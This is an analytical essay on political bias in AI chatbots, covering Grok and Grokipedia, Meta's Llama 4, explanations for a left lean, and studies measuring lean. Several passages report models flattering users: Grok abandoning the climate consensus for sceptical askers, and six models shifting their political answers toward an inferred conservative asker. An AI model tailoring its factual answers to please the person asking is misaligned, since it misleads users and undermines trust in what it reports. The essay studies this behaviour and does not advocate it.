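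Suppose Grok labels the claim "a higher minimum wage does not cost jobs" as an error. It could remove that claim from every newspaper article and economics paper in the collection and leave the rest of each document intact. The next model's training data would then rarely include the claim, even in descriptions of what some economists believe. Rewriting documents would keep useful text that is lost when whole documents are filtered out, and it would be no easier for outsiders to trace.

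The plan is also circular. Grok was trained on the same uncorrected data that Musk calls garbage, so without further guidance it would probably reproduce most of the views he objects to. To get a different result, somebody would have to tell it what counts as an error, and that person would have more influence over the model's politics than anyone who edits a system prompt. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher whom Musk dismissed from Twitter in 2022, told Axios that changing the data would be "fairly expensive" but that she would not put it past xAI to try. Besides post-training, Axios describes training a smaller model on a larger one and adding an ideological slant in the process.

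The announcement is strong evidence of what Musk wanted, but it doesn't establish that xAI carried out the retraining. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, is the closest thing to a rewritten body of knowledge that outsiders can examine. It appeared in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared its biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's. The study used a classifier, a program that sorts text, to estimate how likely each sentence's author was to support conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, 89 percent of the Republican biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. For Democratic biographies, the average difference was small.

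The politicians' own voting records offer an explanation other than favouritism. Koch and Posztos used a score based on votes in Congress, which runs from roughly −1 for the most liberal members to 1 for the most conservative. The difference between the two encyclopedias was about 0.067 + 0.227 × the score, so a conservative at 0.5 shifts right by 0.18 and a liberal at −0.5 shifts left by about 0.05. The encyclopedia exaggerates both sides and adds a smaller general shift to the right. Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent heavily showed no clear extra shift, which counts against the idea that the owner's allies get special treatment.

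The classifier can't always distinguish an author who shares a politician's views from one who describes them at length, so some of the stretching may only reflect more detailed descriptions. Still, removing a left-wing slant from Wikipedia should move most biographies in the same direction, and the pattern does not look much like that. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes an earlier, smaller study that fits Musk's account better. In six pairs of articles, both encyclopedias mostly framed their subjects from the left, but Grokipedia did so a little less.

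### Meta, and the government as a customer

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it made a concession useful to conservatives: all leading models "historically have leaned left when it comes to debated political and social topics", according to Axios. Meta said it wanted to remove bias and have Llama "articulate both sides of a contentious issue".

Meta reported that Llama 3.3 refused 7 percent of requests on debated political and social topics, and that Llama 4 refused less than 2 percent. These figures do not show whether Meta changed the training documents, the preference tuning or something else. They are also weak evidence about political lean. A model that refuses less often may become more even-handed if it had mostly refused requests from one side, or it may express its existing preferences more often.

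Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the statement "a pretty blatant ideological play" for the Trump administration's favour. GLAAD, an LGBTQ rights organisation, told Axios that Llama 4 had begun to mention discredited conversion therapy in some answers, which GLAAD considered false balance. Axios also cites a 2023 study in which an earlier Llama gave the most right-wing authoritarian answers of the models tested, making Meta's own model an awkward example of the problem Meta described.

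The timing only partly supports Hanna. Meta made its statement three months before the purchasing order, although Trump's January order and Vance's speech in Paris had already made the administration's wishes clear. Officials have since applied pressure more directly. Becher reports that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of trying to "backdoor woke AI", an accusation that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called inaccurate. She adds that Meta took on the right-wing influencer Robby Starbuck as an AI adviser shortly after the July order. These events show why a company might change some of its models' answers before anyone asked, but not that an official changed any particular answer.

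### Telling a correction from a new slant

Conservatives have a good reply to most of this. If models lean left to begin with, moving one to the right makes it more neutral, and only people who were happy with the original lean will call the change a slant. Musk describes his changes to Grok this way, as deleting errors and making it "maximally truth-seeking", and Meta's statement supports the premise that models start out leaning left.

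The *Times* test can't settle the matter, because each side can read it in its own favour. Critics of Musk treat the version of Grok without instructions as neutral, while someone who thinks that ChatGPT and Gemini lean left will see the same results as evidence of a correction. A change intended as a correction can also be inaccurate. Google's images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers apparently came from an attempt to correct for a lack of diversity in training images. The Google case also counts against Molloy's remark that Musk is the one person who has been caught.

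Steering is easier to distinguish from correction on questions of fact, because a correction should leave true answers unchanged. Krugman argues that chatbots mostly summarise expert opinion on subjects such as climate change and tax cuts, and that the only way to move Grok right was to get it to accept conspiracy theories. That last claim is too strong, although the Hitler posts make it more plausible. The *Times* found rightward movement on many questions about government and the economy, where an answer can favour smaller government without relying on a conspiracy theory.

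Krugman's worry has more support on climate change. Timoneda scored answers from 0 to 10 by how closely they followed the scientific consensus. Grok 4.3 averaged 9.64 when it had no information about the user, but 6.78 with users who had expressed strong scepticism, and about a quarter of its answers to sceptics sided with them outright. The user's views changed the scores of GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral by less than 0.2 points. Grok could evidently give the accepted answer but departed from it for some users, which is hard to describe as deleting errors.

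Its answers on political violence are a subtler case. The June reply that angered the user was about which side's violence is more deadly, while the answer the *Times* got under the July prompt was that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. One side can account for more deaths and the other for more incidents, so a correction would report both measures instead of replacing one that suits one side with one that suits the other.

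When a question has no factual answer, researchers can check whether a model treats people on opposite sides the same way. A correction should narrow any gap in treatment. On abortion, Grok 3 accommodated liberals and conservatives alike, while Grok 4.3 accommodated mainly conservatives. That looks more like a new slant than a correction, though the comparison rests on few answers from Grok 3. The fertility answer is easier to judge. "What is the greatest threat to Western civilisation?" is a matter of opinion, so a neutral fix would have set out several views. Instead, Grok replaced one contested answer with another that its owner held.

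Outsiders can do some of this checking themselves. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tested a method for detecting ideological steering on Grok 4's published prompt and a version rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The method appeared to work on a prompt of that length. It can reveal that someone changed the instructions, but not which version was fair. To judge fairness, outsiders would need xAI to say before each change what it considered wrong with the old answers and what result would count as fixed. xAI would also have to keep old releases available. Nobody outside the company can now query Grok 3, and Timoneda could compare the two releases only because he had saved his Grok 3 conversations.

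## The view that the lean is a by-product nobody planned

Vance and Molloy both blame people who want chatbots to take a side. The researcher David Rozado thinks the lean could arise without anyone wanting it. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), he gave 11 political tests to 24 chatbots, and most of the chatbots came out left of centre. He warned that this did not prove developers had injected their politics. He wrote that the lean "may be an unintentional byproduct" of the instructions given to annotators (the people who write or rate example answers), or of prevailing cultural norms.

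People who hold this view give three explanations. The written web may contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text, training a chatbot to be harmless may favour values that the left stresses, or training it to be truthful may make it lean left.

### The text on the web

Meta gave the first explanation when it released Llama 4, saying that models had leaned left "due to the types of training data available on the internet". Musk had also blamed the internet in December 2023, after a user complained that Grok was as woke as ChatGPT. He replied that the internet is "overrun with woke nonsense" (Business Today, 2023). According to NDTV, the commentator Jordan Peterson added that academic texts were just as bad. So critics on the right accept the explanation that Meta offers as an excuse, though they mean it as a complaint.

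If arguments for a higher minimum wage outnumber arguments against it in the training text, a base model will produce arguments for it more readily. Ceron and colleagues found 1.66 to 6.29 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones in every collection they examined.

It is less clear which sources are responsible. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) points to Wikipedia, newspapers and academic papers, since journalists and academics lean left on average, but he notes that these sources make up only a small part of the training text in open models. Brookings says that Reddit and Wikipedia supply a plurality of training data, but Olmo's data came mostly from general web pages. However, a source's share of the political text matters more than its share of all text. Wikipedia could be a tiny part of the training data and still supply much of what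 a model learns about a senator.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned most clearly left and libertarian in English, while some gave more centrist or right-leaning answers in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian. Differences between the web text in each language could explain this. Another possible explanation is that developers do most of their post-training in English and its effects are weaker in other languages.

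Models from different companies also lean in similar ways, which *The Hidden Bias* (2025) attributes to a shared "politically-tilted informational well". Rozado notes that the lean may also have spread from ChatGPT, since some developers trained their models on its answers, but he doubts that this accounts for every model.

Conservatives reply that selecting sources is a choice. In its own announcement, Meta says that it filters its training data and that Llama 4 gave strongly leaning answers half as often as Llama 3.3 on a set of contentious topics. The internet can't have changed that much in the few months between releases, so Meta's decisions must have affected the lean. Outsiders also can't check Meta's explanation. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta scored zero on disclosing the main public datasets it used.

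This reply doesn't show partisan intent, because a company may never have thought about political balance when it built its first models. But if it keeps the same sources after announcing that its models lean left, it is making a decision.

### Training a chatbot to be harmless

Developers often summarise their aims for a chatbot as "helpful, harmless and honest". Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that this training makes a left lean unavoidable. He puts the cause in post-training and says that models do not simply absorb the lean from the web. His argument has five steps:

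1. Post-training teaches a model what counts as harm, and every definition of harm involves values.
2. In practice, developers try to prevent hate speech, harassment, misinformation and the exclusion of minorities.
3. These aims match the values that liberals stress most, which are avoiding harm and treating people fairly. Conservatives also stress loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers' guidelines leave out.
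4. An honest model follows the best evidence, and people on the far right more often reject expert findings on climate change and vaccines.
5. A harmless and honest model must therefore lean left, and removing the lean would make it more harmful or less truthful.

He concludes that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are arguing against AI safety training. His argument barely relies on helpfulness, which may counteract the lean, because a conservative who asks for a newspaper column wants a conservative one.

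The first step is the strongest. "Avoid harm" leaves open whose harm counts, even though it sounds neutral. On abortion, some people focus on harm to the fetus and others on the harm a ban does to the woman. Conservatives also argue from harm when they ask for more police or stricter drug laws. On the minimum wage, a developer could count either low pay or lost jobs as the harm. According to *From Bias to Positionality* (2026), such cases are settled in practice by the designers who write the guidelines and the annotators who rate answers, some of them poorly paid workers in Kenya.

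Conservatives can use the same point against Hagendorff. If developers define harm, they could define it differently and get a different lean. He half concedes this when he writes that values such as community, authority and sacredness "are simply not considered" in current work on alignment. Developers could correct that omission, so it doesn't make the lean inevitable. He could answer that a model that gave weight to authority would be less harmless, but that assumes the definition of harm that conservatives dispute. His argument makes it plausible that harmlessness training as companies now practise it favours the left, but it doesn't show that all such training must.

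Hagendorff's description of left and right is also one-sided. He cites published psychology studies which found that liberals are on average more open, flexible and reflective, while conservatives are more rigid and, in one study, more manipulative. He also cites published political science studies which found that left-led governments spend less on the military and reduce inequality, and that Americans under liberal state governments live longer. He words some of these findings cautiously, but he mentions no measure on which the right does better and no left-wing government that harmed its own people. He treats military spending as a mark against the right, although supporters of that spending think a strong army prevents wars. The life expectancy figures can't by themselves separate the effect of policy from that of income.

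He also judges both sides by ethical theories that put harm reduction and distributive justice first. The left does well on that standard partly because it has the same priorities, and a standard built on property rights or stable families might reverse the ranking. In any case, a developer can't use the average personality of liberal voters to work out which answer about the minimum wage is harmless.

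His third step relies on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who found that conservatives care about harm and fairness as well as their other concerns. These values also don't divide neatly into left and right inside AI models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. A Gemma-based model scored "Love" highest as a one-word answer to what the greatest thing ever is, and a Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. On positively worded questions, the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher than the Llama-based models did, and the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher. Each group combined values that Hagendorff assigns to opposite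 sides. Conservative values can evidently reach a reward model through its base model, even if the developer's guidelines leave them out.

Rozado rejects the word "inevitable" because he has trained a model to lean right. He fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 32,000 passages, including articles from *National Review* and books by Thomas Sowell, and its test results moved to the right. But Hagendorff's claim covers only harmless and honest models, and Rozado did not test whether his "RightWingGPT" was still harmless or honest. The same doubt applies to Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab. Brookings found that it landed in the most conservative category of a Pew Research quiz but changed its answer to 42.5 percent of questions when asked again, though the inconsistency may only mean that Gab trained it badly.

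Better evidence comes from mainstream models. Harrison (2025) reports that Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors made many models more neutral by slightly changing the prompt, and that users trusted the new answers more. An answer about taxes can be more balanced without being harmful or false. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study with 7,434 participants, found that on a few issues conservatives approved of most models' ordinary answers more than liberals did.

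The lean can also depend on how researchers ask. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models a Swiss political questionnaire and then had them vote on real Swiss referendums. They agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire but with centre parties on the referendums. Two models voted no on 83 to 94 percent of proposals, whether progressive or conservative. The models had the same harmlessness training in both tests, so that training did not commit them to the left on concrete decisions.

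Models' political positions may not be very firm either. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models, all of which leaned left by default. When the person asking was a conservative Republican, their answers moved right eight times as far as they moved left for a progressive Democrat. Part of that difference may be because a model that starts on the left has more room to move right. Still, if harmlessness training had firmly set the models' political values, a sentence about the user should not have shifted their answers so far.

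A more modest version of Hagendorff's argument withstands these objections. The researcher Luca Rettenberger told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that he had expected a left lean because developers train models to be uncontroversial and right-leaning views are often more contentious. This explanation doesn't require the left to be more ethical. But it depends on whom the developer wants to avoid offending, since raters from rural Alabama might find different opinions contentious.

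### Training a chatbot to be truthful

The third explanation is that truth itself pulls models to the left. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models that are now old and small. The team had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. One pair contrasts the claim that investment in clean energy will create jobs with the claim that subsidies for it distort the market. The team then had reward models score every statement. Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, all gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores.

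Those preferences could reflect the raters' politics, so the researchers next trained their own reward models on facts. They started from three sizes of Pythia, a family of open base models, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each one to score true answers above false ones, using four separate datasets:

- SciQ, a set of science questions.
- FEVER, which contains claims about people and things taken from Wikipedia.
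- TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt models into false answers.
- A set of 4,000 simple true and false statements that GPT-4 and Gemini had written.

The left-leaning statements again scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The gap usually grew with model size.

The team then looked for ordinary explanations. It found political content in about 2 percent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 percent of the other datasets, and removed this content before training. It also checked whether wording could produce the lean. For example, if false statements and right-leaning statements both use "not" more often, a model might give right-leaning statements lower scores because of that word. A simple program based only on short word sequences showed a similar lean on the statements from GPT-4 and Gemini, but not on the other three datasets, so wording may explain the result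 only for that dataset.

The lean varied widely by topic. Each figure in the table below is the overall lean in the team's statistical model plus the model's adjustment for that topic. A negative figure means that left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so the sizes of their figures can't be compared directly.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on facts |
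|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Minimum wage | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |

Hagendorff cites this study and suggests that training for truth moves models left because it makes them accept the scientific consensus on climate and public health. The results by topic don't fit that explanation well. The models trained on facts leaned left more than three times as strongly on labour unions as on climate change, yet there is no scientific consensus on whether unions are good. On healthcare they leaned very slightly right. On the minimum wage they were close to neutral, while the models trained on human preferences clearly favoured the left.

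Conservatives also reply that people who compile facts bring their own views to them. FEVER comes from Wikipedia, which Rozado and others consider left-leaning. *Fact-check?* (2026) describes a study in which professional fact-checkers agreed with one another on only 59.3 percent of ratings for 188 posts on X, so a dataset's labels can depend on who checked the claims. But this objection has little force against SciQ, because a chemistry question is unlikely to reflect its author's politics.

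It works better against the political statements, since GPT-3.5 wrote both sides. In the pair about gay rights, the left-leaning statement is a call for equal rights and protections. The right-leaning one is that marriage should be between a man and a woman, and that LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values. The second statement is harsher and includes a claim that many people would call false. The researchers also had another model classify the statements. It gave the left-leaning ones an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, and the right-leaning ones an average probability of 0.65 of being conservative. If GPT-3.5 wrote less convincing conservative statements, reward models may have scored them lower for that reason.

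The lean could also come from the base model. Christian and colleagues later found that reward models keep some of their base model's values even after identical training. Fulay and colleagues used only Pythia, which may have picked up a lean from its pre-training text, one that any training on right and wrong answers would bring out. If so, their experiment would support the explanation based on web text.

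A newer experiment found a similar default lean and showed how easily it can change. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, trained classifiers to distinguish true from false statements by reading the internal activity of a small Llama model. The training statements covered only uncontroversial facts, such as who directed a film. The classifiers then rated 360 disputed political claims and marked as true most of those that liberals tend to endorse. When the researchers told the model to respond as a conservative Republican, the classifiers gave the typical liberal claim well below a 50 percent probability of being true. Even then, the model still rarely denied climate change. The classifiers seem to detect what a speaker with a given outlook would accept, so their default readings are poor evidence that liberal claims are truer.

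Another way to test the third explanation is to count a chatbot's mistakes. If models lean left only because they are accurate, their errors should not favour the left. To test Hagendorff's argument, Just Facts, a research organisation, asked chatbots 100 multiple-choice questions, some about false beliefs common on the left and others about false beliefs common on the right. Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered 94 percent correctly when the tempting error was right-wing and 75 percent when it was left-wing. Gemini and Claude had smaller gaps in the same direction, and Grok had one in the opposite direction, but only ChatGPT's was statistically significant.

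This suggests that some of ChatGPT's lean is plain error, though much depends on which questions Just Facts chose, a choice any fact-checker has to make. For example, Just Facts asked what share of households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty "on an average day". The correct answer is less than 1 percent, but the figure for a whole year would be higher.

The best support for the idea that accuracy has political effects comes from Grok, because its owner wanted the opposite result. Hvylya, citing the philosopher Dan Williams, reports that Grok's fact-checks roughly match those of professionals when it can search the web, and that it labelled Republicans' posts as misinformation more often than Democrats' posts. This evidence is not decisive, because users choose which posts Grok checks, and its searches may return the same news sites that fact-checkers read.

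### The same effects without the motive

Most people who think the lean is unplanned still consider it a problem. In a 2025 report published with the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado warned that a lean shared by most chatbots could make public opinion more uniform, or divide people into those who trust AI and those who see it as a tool of manipulation. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) calls the gap between ChatGPT's values and the average American's "concerning". Vance could agree with all of this. Hagendorff, the exception, accepts that models lean left and thinks they should.

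They disagree with Vance about motive, and this leads to different predictions. If progressive owners were responsible for the lean, it should be missing from the models of a company whose owner dislikes it. But Musk was complaining about Grok's answers within weeks of its launch, and Rozado's 2025 ranking still placed an early version moderately to the left. This is good evidence that a model can lean left even if the company's owner doesn't want it to. The opinions of staff or annotators could still have affected Grok without Musk's approval.

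Some remedies could help whether or not anyone intended the lean. Brookings recommends recruiting annotators with more varied politics and backgrounds and giving them fuller guidelines. Rozado wants developers to disclose their training data and measure their models' political lean, and independent organisations to monitor the results.

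## Do today's chatbots lean politically, and by how much?

In June 2026, *The Washington Post* put political questions to six chatbots and checked which side's arguments each answer contained. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. DeepSeek's V4 Pro did so in 70 percent, Gab's Arya in 50, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 and xAI's Grok 4.3 in 40. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented arguments from both sides in 93 percent of its answers.

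All six chatbots gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones, including Arya, which Gab says it built with "Christian values and conservative principles", and Grok, which gave the most right-only answers. GPT-5.5 gave only one right-only answer. GPT-5.5 also backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system, in which the government insures everyone. Both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades.

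The *Post* labelled 180 answers, 30 from each model, so only large differences between models are informative. Claude gave 13 left-only answers and Grok gave 12, an order that a second run could easily reverse. GPT-5.5 gave 24 and Gemini gave two, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

### One question, four methods

Counting arguments is one of four common ways to measure a lean. Researchers also give chatbots fixed questionnaires, compare their answers with the positions of political parties, or ask people from both parties whether an answer looks slanted. These methods can give very different results for the same chatbot.

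Suppose a chatbot with a mild preference for abolishing the death penalty is asked whether the United States should do so. In a long answer, it describes deterrence and justice for victims' families, then wrongful convictions, and concludes that the risk of executing an innocent person makes the case for abolition slightly stronger than the case against it.

| Method | What researchers ask for | Result for this chatbot |
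|---|---|---|
| Fixed questionnaire | Agree or disagree that the state should keep the death penalty | "Disagree", which counts as fully left |
| Voting-advice test | Yes, neutral or no, for comparison with each party | "No", a perfect match with a party that wants abolition |
| Ratings by users | A free answer, which 100 people then judge | 40 people see a left slant, 50 see none and 10 see a right slant |
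| Coding of arguments | A free answer, in which a coder looks for each side's arguments | Both sides are present, so the answer counts as balanced |

The chatbot and the ratings are invented, but real tests differ in these ways. A questionnaire shows the direction of a mild preference but not how mild it is. Counting arguments can miss a preference, because an answer can include both sides and still favour one in its conclusion. The count also depends on the answer's length. If limited to 30 words, this chatbot might mention only wrongful convictions, and the coder would mark the answer as left only.

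### The effect of the *Post*'s instructions

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an article on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes the *Post*'s instructions, which told the chatbots to write at a ninth-grade level, stay within 30 words and not give "the essay" a title. The writer repeated the test on two of the models, then removed the instructions in stages and finally dropped the questions that seemed unfair.

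| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Same instructions, repeated | About the same | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions, fringe questions removed | 15.8% | 0% |

The fringe questions were ones where few people on the right support the supposedly right-wing answer. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Answering no counted as left-leaning, although most Republicans would probably agree with that answer. The author kept only questions on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one.

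That rule is sensible, but the instructions made a bigger difference than the questions did. Even the word "essay" may have mattered, since essays usually argue for one side, though the difference was within the margin of error. Few people limit a chatbot to 30 words, but short answers do occur in ordinary use, such as when a voice assistant replies aloud. A chatbot with room for only one argument evidently tends to choose the left's.

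The graders were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, so OpenAI and Anthropic models judged answers from other models made by the same companies. This overlap probably does not explain the drop, because GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 178 of the *Post*'s 180 labels.

GPT-5.5 still showed some left lean in the replication. When the graders looked for any preference, they found that 72.6 percent of its answers to the fairer questions favoured the left at least somewhat, and 21.1 percent didn't seriously address the right's arguments. When they considered evidence, framing and conclusion together, they rated 67.4 percent of the answers left of centre, but only 10.5 percent solidly left. Claude Opus 4.8 took no side in 81.1 percent of its answers and was centre-left in 15.8 percent.

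The author calls Trump's complaints about left-wing AI a "false narrative", so the finding that GPT-5.5 usually leans left goes against the author's sympathies. The *Post* seems to have exaggerated how often the model leaves out the other side, but it was right that the model leans left.

### What Democrats and Republicans see

The *Post* modelled its test on a 2025 study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, who let the public decide what counts as slanted. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Then 10,007 Americans compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which model had written them, and made 180,126 judgements (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

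On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven of them. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Musk's xAI came second. Google's and DeepSeek's models were, on average, statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

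The most important result is that Republicans and Democrats both saw a slant in the same direction, though Democrats saw a smaller one. If only Republicans had noticed it, they might simply have disliked what they read, but Democrats had less reason to object.

The models do not all lean the same way on every question, even if their averages do. *AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) reports how people rated the models' answers on the death penalty. They rated an answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba as left-leaning. It said that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable" and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. They rated an answer from Gemini as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning.

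The team repeated the study with models available in late summer 2025. This time Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable left slant, and Grok had the strongest. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models for which Hall gives results by party. Grok's result is surprising because *The New York Times* had found its public version moving right that July. The *Times* also found that Grok answered differently without xAI's public instructions, so its rating may depend on which version researchers use.

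DeepSeek's results are also hard to reconcile. Americans rated its models as neutral on average in 2025, but a year later the *Post* found that 70 percent of V4 Pro's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. The newer model may lean further left. It is also possible that a short, one-sided answer sounds moderate to readers who have never heard the arguments it omits and so don't notice they are missing.

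In the same study, a small change to the prompt, an instruction to take a neutral stance, made many models more neutral. With this instruction, one of Google's models gave strong arguments on both sides of the death penalty and wrote that there was "no widespread consensus". People, especially Republicans, saw less of a left slant in the neutral answers. They also rated these answers as better and were more willing to consider using the model.

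A developer can therefore reduce a perceived slant without retraining the model. But the test does not show that the underlying preference disappears. A model may word its answers more cautiously and still pick the same side if a user insists on a verdict. Hall also told Harrison that neutral answers can favour the status quo. On abolition, for instance, a chatbot that reports only that opinion is divided gives readers little reason to support changing the law.

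Hall reports that Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher than left-leaning or right-leaning ones. Still, Republicans and Democrats each rated answers that leaned their own way higher than the other party did.

### Fixed questionnaires

Much of the early evidence that chatbots lean left came from questionnaires, especially the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. *The Hidden Bias* used it on eight models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, allowing them only to agree or disagree with each statement. On a scale from −1 for fully left to 1 for fully right, their economic scores ran from −0.57 to −0.92. All eight also scored as libertarian on the social scale, though less consistently. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat,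 Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared models using three questionnaires and found that closed commercial models scored as more culturally progressive than models that anyone can download.

Critics objected early on to tests that force models to choose from set answers. Willison (2023) reports that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor checked a widely discussed paper on ChatGPT's political bias and found that its tests used an older GPT-3 model instead of ChatGPT. They also found that the models were far more likely to give unbiased answers to open questions. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues showed that changing the wording around the same Political Compass statements significantly changed a model's position, and that models responded differently when they could answer freely.

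*Only a Little to the Left* tried to improve on the Political Compass, which it criticized for having little documentation and including loaded or irrelevant statements, such as one about astrology. It combined the Compass with items from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades, to get 89 statements. It used three versions of each statement, one of which reversed the political meaning, and ten different introductions. Eleven models answered every combination three times, giving 88,110 responses.

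To score a model, the researchers took the share of right-leaning statements it agreed with and subtracted the share it disagreed with. They did the same for left-leaning statements, subtracted that result from the first, and halved the difference. For example, a model that agrees with 30 percent of right-leaning statements and disagrees with 50 percent gets −0.2 for those statements. If it also agrees with 70 percent of left-leaning statements and disagrees with 20 percent, it gets 0.5 for those, and its final score is (−0.2 − 0.5)/2, or −0.35. As in Ceron and colleagues' test, a model that agrees with everything scores 0.

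No model came out clearly on the right. GPT-4 was close to the centre and GPT-3.5 was well to the left, but the most left-leaning models were only about halfway to the extreme. The Political Compass put GPT-3.5 further left than the World Values Survey did, and it also exaggerated the cultural lean of several smaller models. The results also depended on how the questions were asked. When asked for an opinion, GPT-4 scored almost exactly in the centre and GPT-3.5 on the left. These models are now old, so the study's criticism of the tests is more useful than its scores.

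Newer studies support that criticism. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) concluded that one run of the Political Compass does not reliably measure a model's position. The economic scale depends on only 18 questions, and for most models the language, instructions and answer format each affected the result. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), nine models leaned the same way on eight of 24 issues. When researchers varied the prompt, a model from the French company Mistral changed sides on 19 issues, while Grok 3 mini changed on only five.

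Repeated tests can still reveal changes over time if researchers use the same method each time. Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted. If the administration's complaints about "woke AI" had changed the other companies' models by then, the quizzes did not detect it.

### The asker and the language

Answers also depend on who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* compared six models' answers to survey questions with those of Democrats and Republicans. On 500 questions that divide the parties sharply, the models were closer to Democrats 70 to 77 percent of the time. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, this fell to between 14 and 43 percent, which by this measure moved all six models from the left to the right.

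Introducing the asker as a university researcher changed almost nothing, possibly because the models already treated the asker as one. When asked who was probably behind the questions, they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of replies. In 75 percent of cases in a separate test, the models predicted that an unidentified asker wanted the answer Democrats prefer. Models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, but these replies fit the rest of the results.

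This limits what a single score can predict. A conservative who mentions their politics may get quite different answers from those used in the published rankings, while someone who reveals nothing probably gets answers closer to the default. The default lean appeared in all six models and on three questionnaires, but it doesn't describe how a chatbot responds to every user.

The language used can also shift a model's answers. GPT-4.1 mini's economic score in *The Hidden Bias* rose from −0.83 in English to about −0.33 in Czech, still left of centre but much closer to it. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, studied the effect in 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. They had the models write supporting, opposing and neutral passages about a position. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the supporting passages from the opposing ones and used it to see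 which side the neutral passages resembled.

The language of the question explained about five times as much of the consistent variation as the choice of model did, so switching languages may change the answers more than switching chatbots. In a separate check, 14.5 percent of the pairs of supporting and opposing passages treated the two sides unequally. Most of these pairs were about gender, immigration or climate change, and the imbalance ran in the same direction for every model.

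### Voting-advice tests

In countries with several large parties, researchers can compare a model's answers with each party's stated positions instead of using a left-right scale. German voters use the Wahl-O-Mat, a website from a federal agency for civic education, to make the same comparison with their own opinions before an election. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave the Wahl-O-Mat's 38 statements to several openly available models, including versions of Llama and DeepSeek, and told them to answer only yes, neutral or no.

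The test codes these answers as 0, 1 and 2. A model's agreement with a party on one statement is 1 − ½|A − B|, where A is the party's answer and B is the model's. If the Wahl-O-Mat included the death penalty statement from the earlier example, the chatbot's "no" would score 1 with a party that also said no, ½ with a neutral party and 0 with a party that said yes. The model's overall agreement with each party is the average over all 38 statements.

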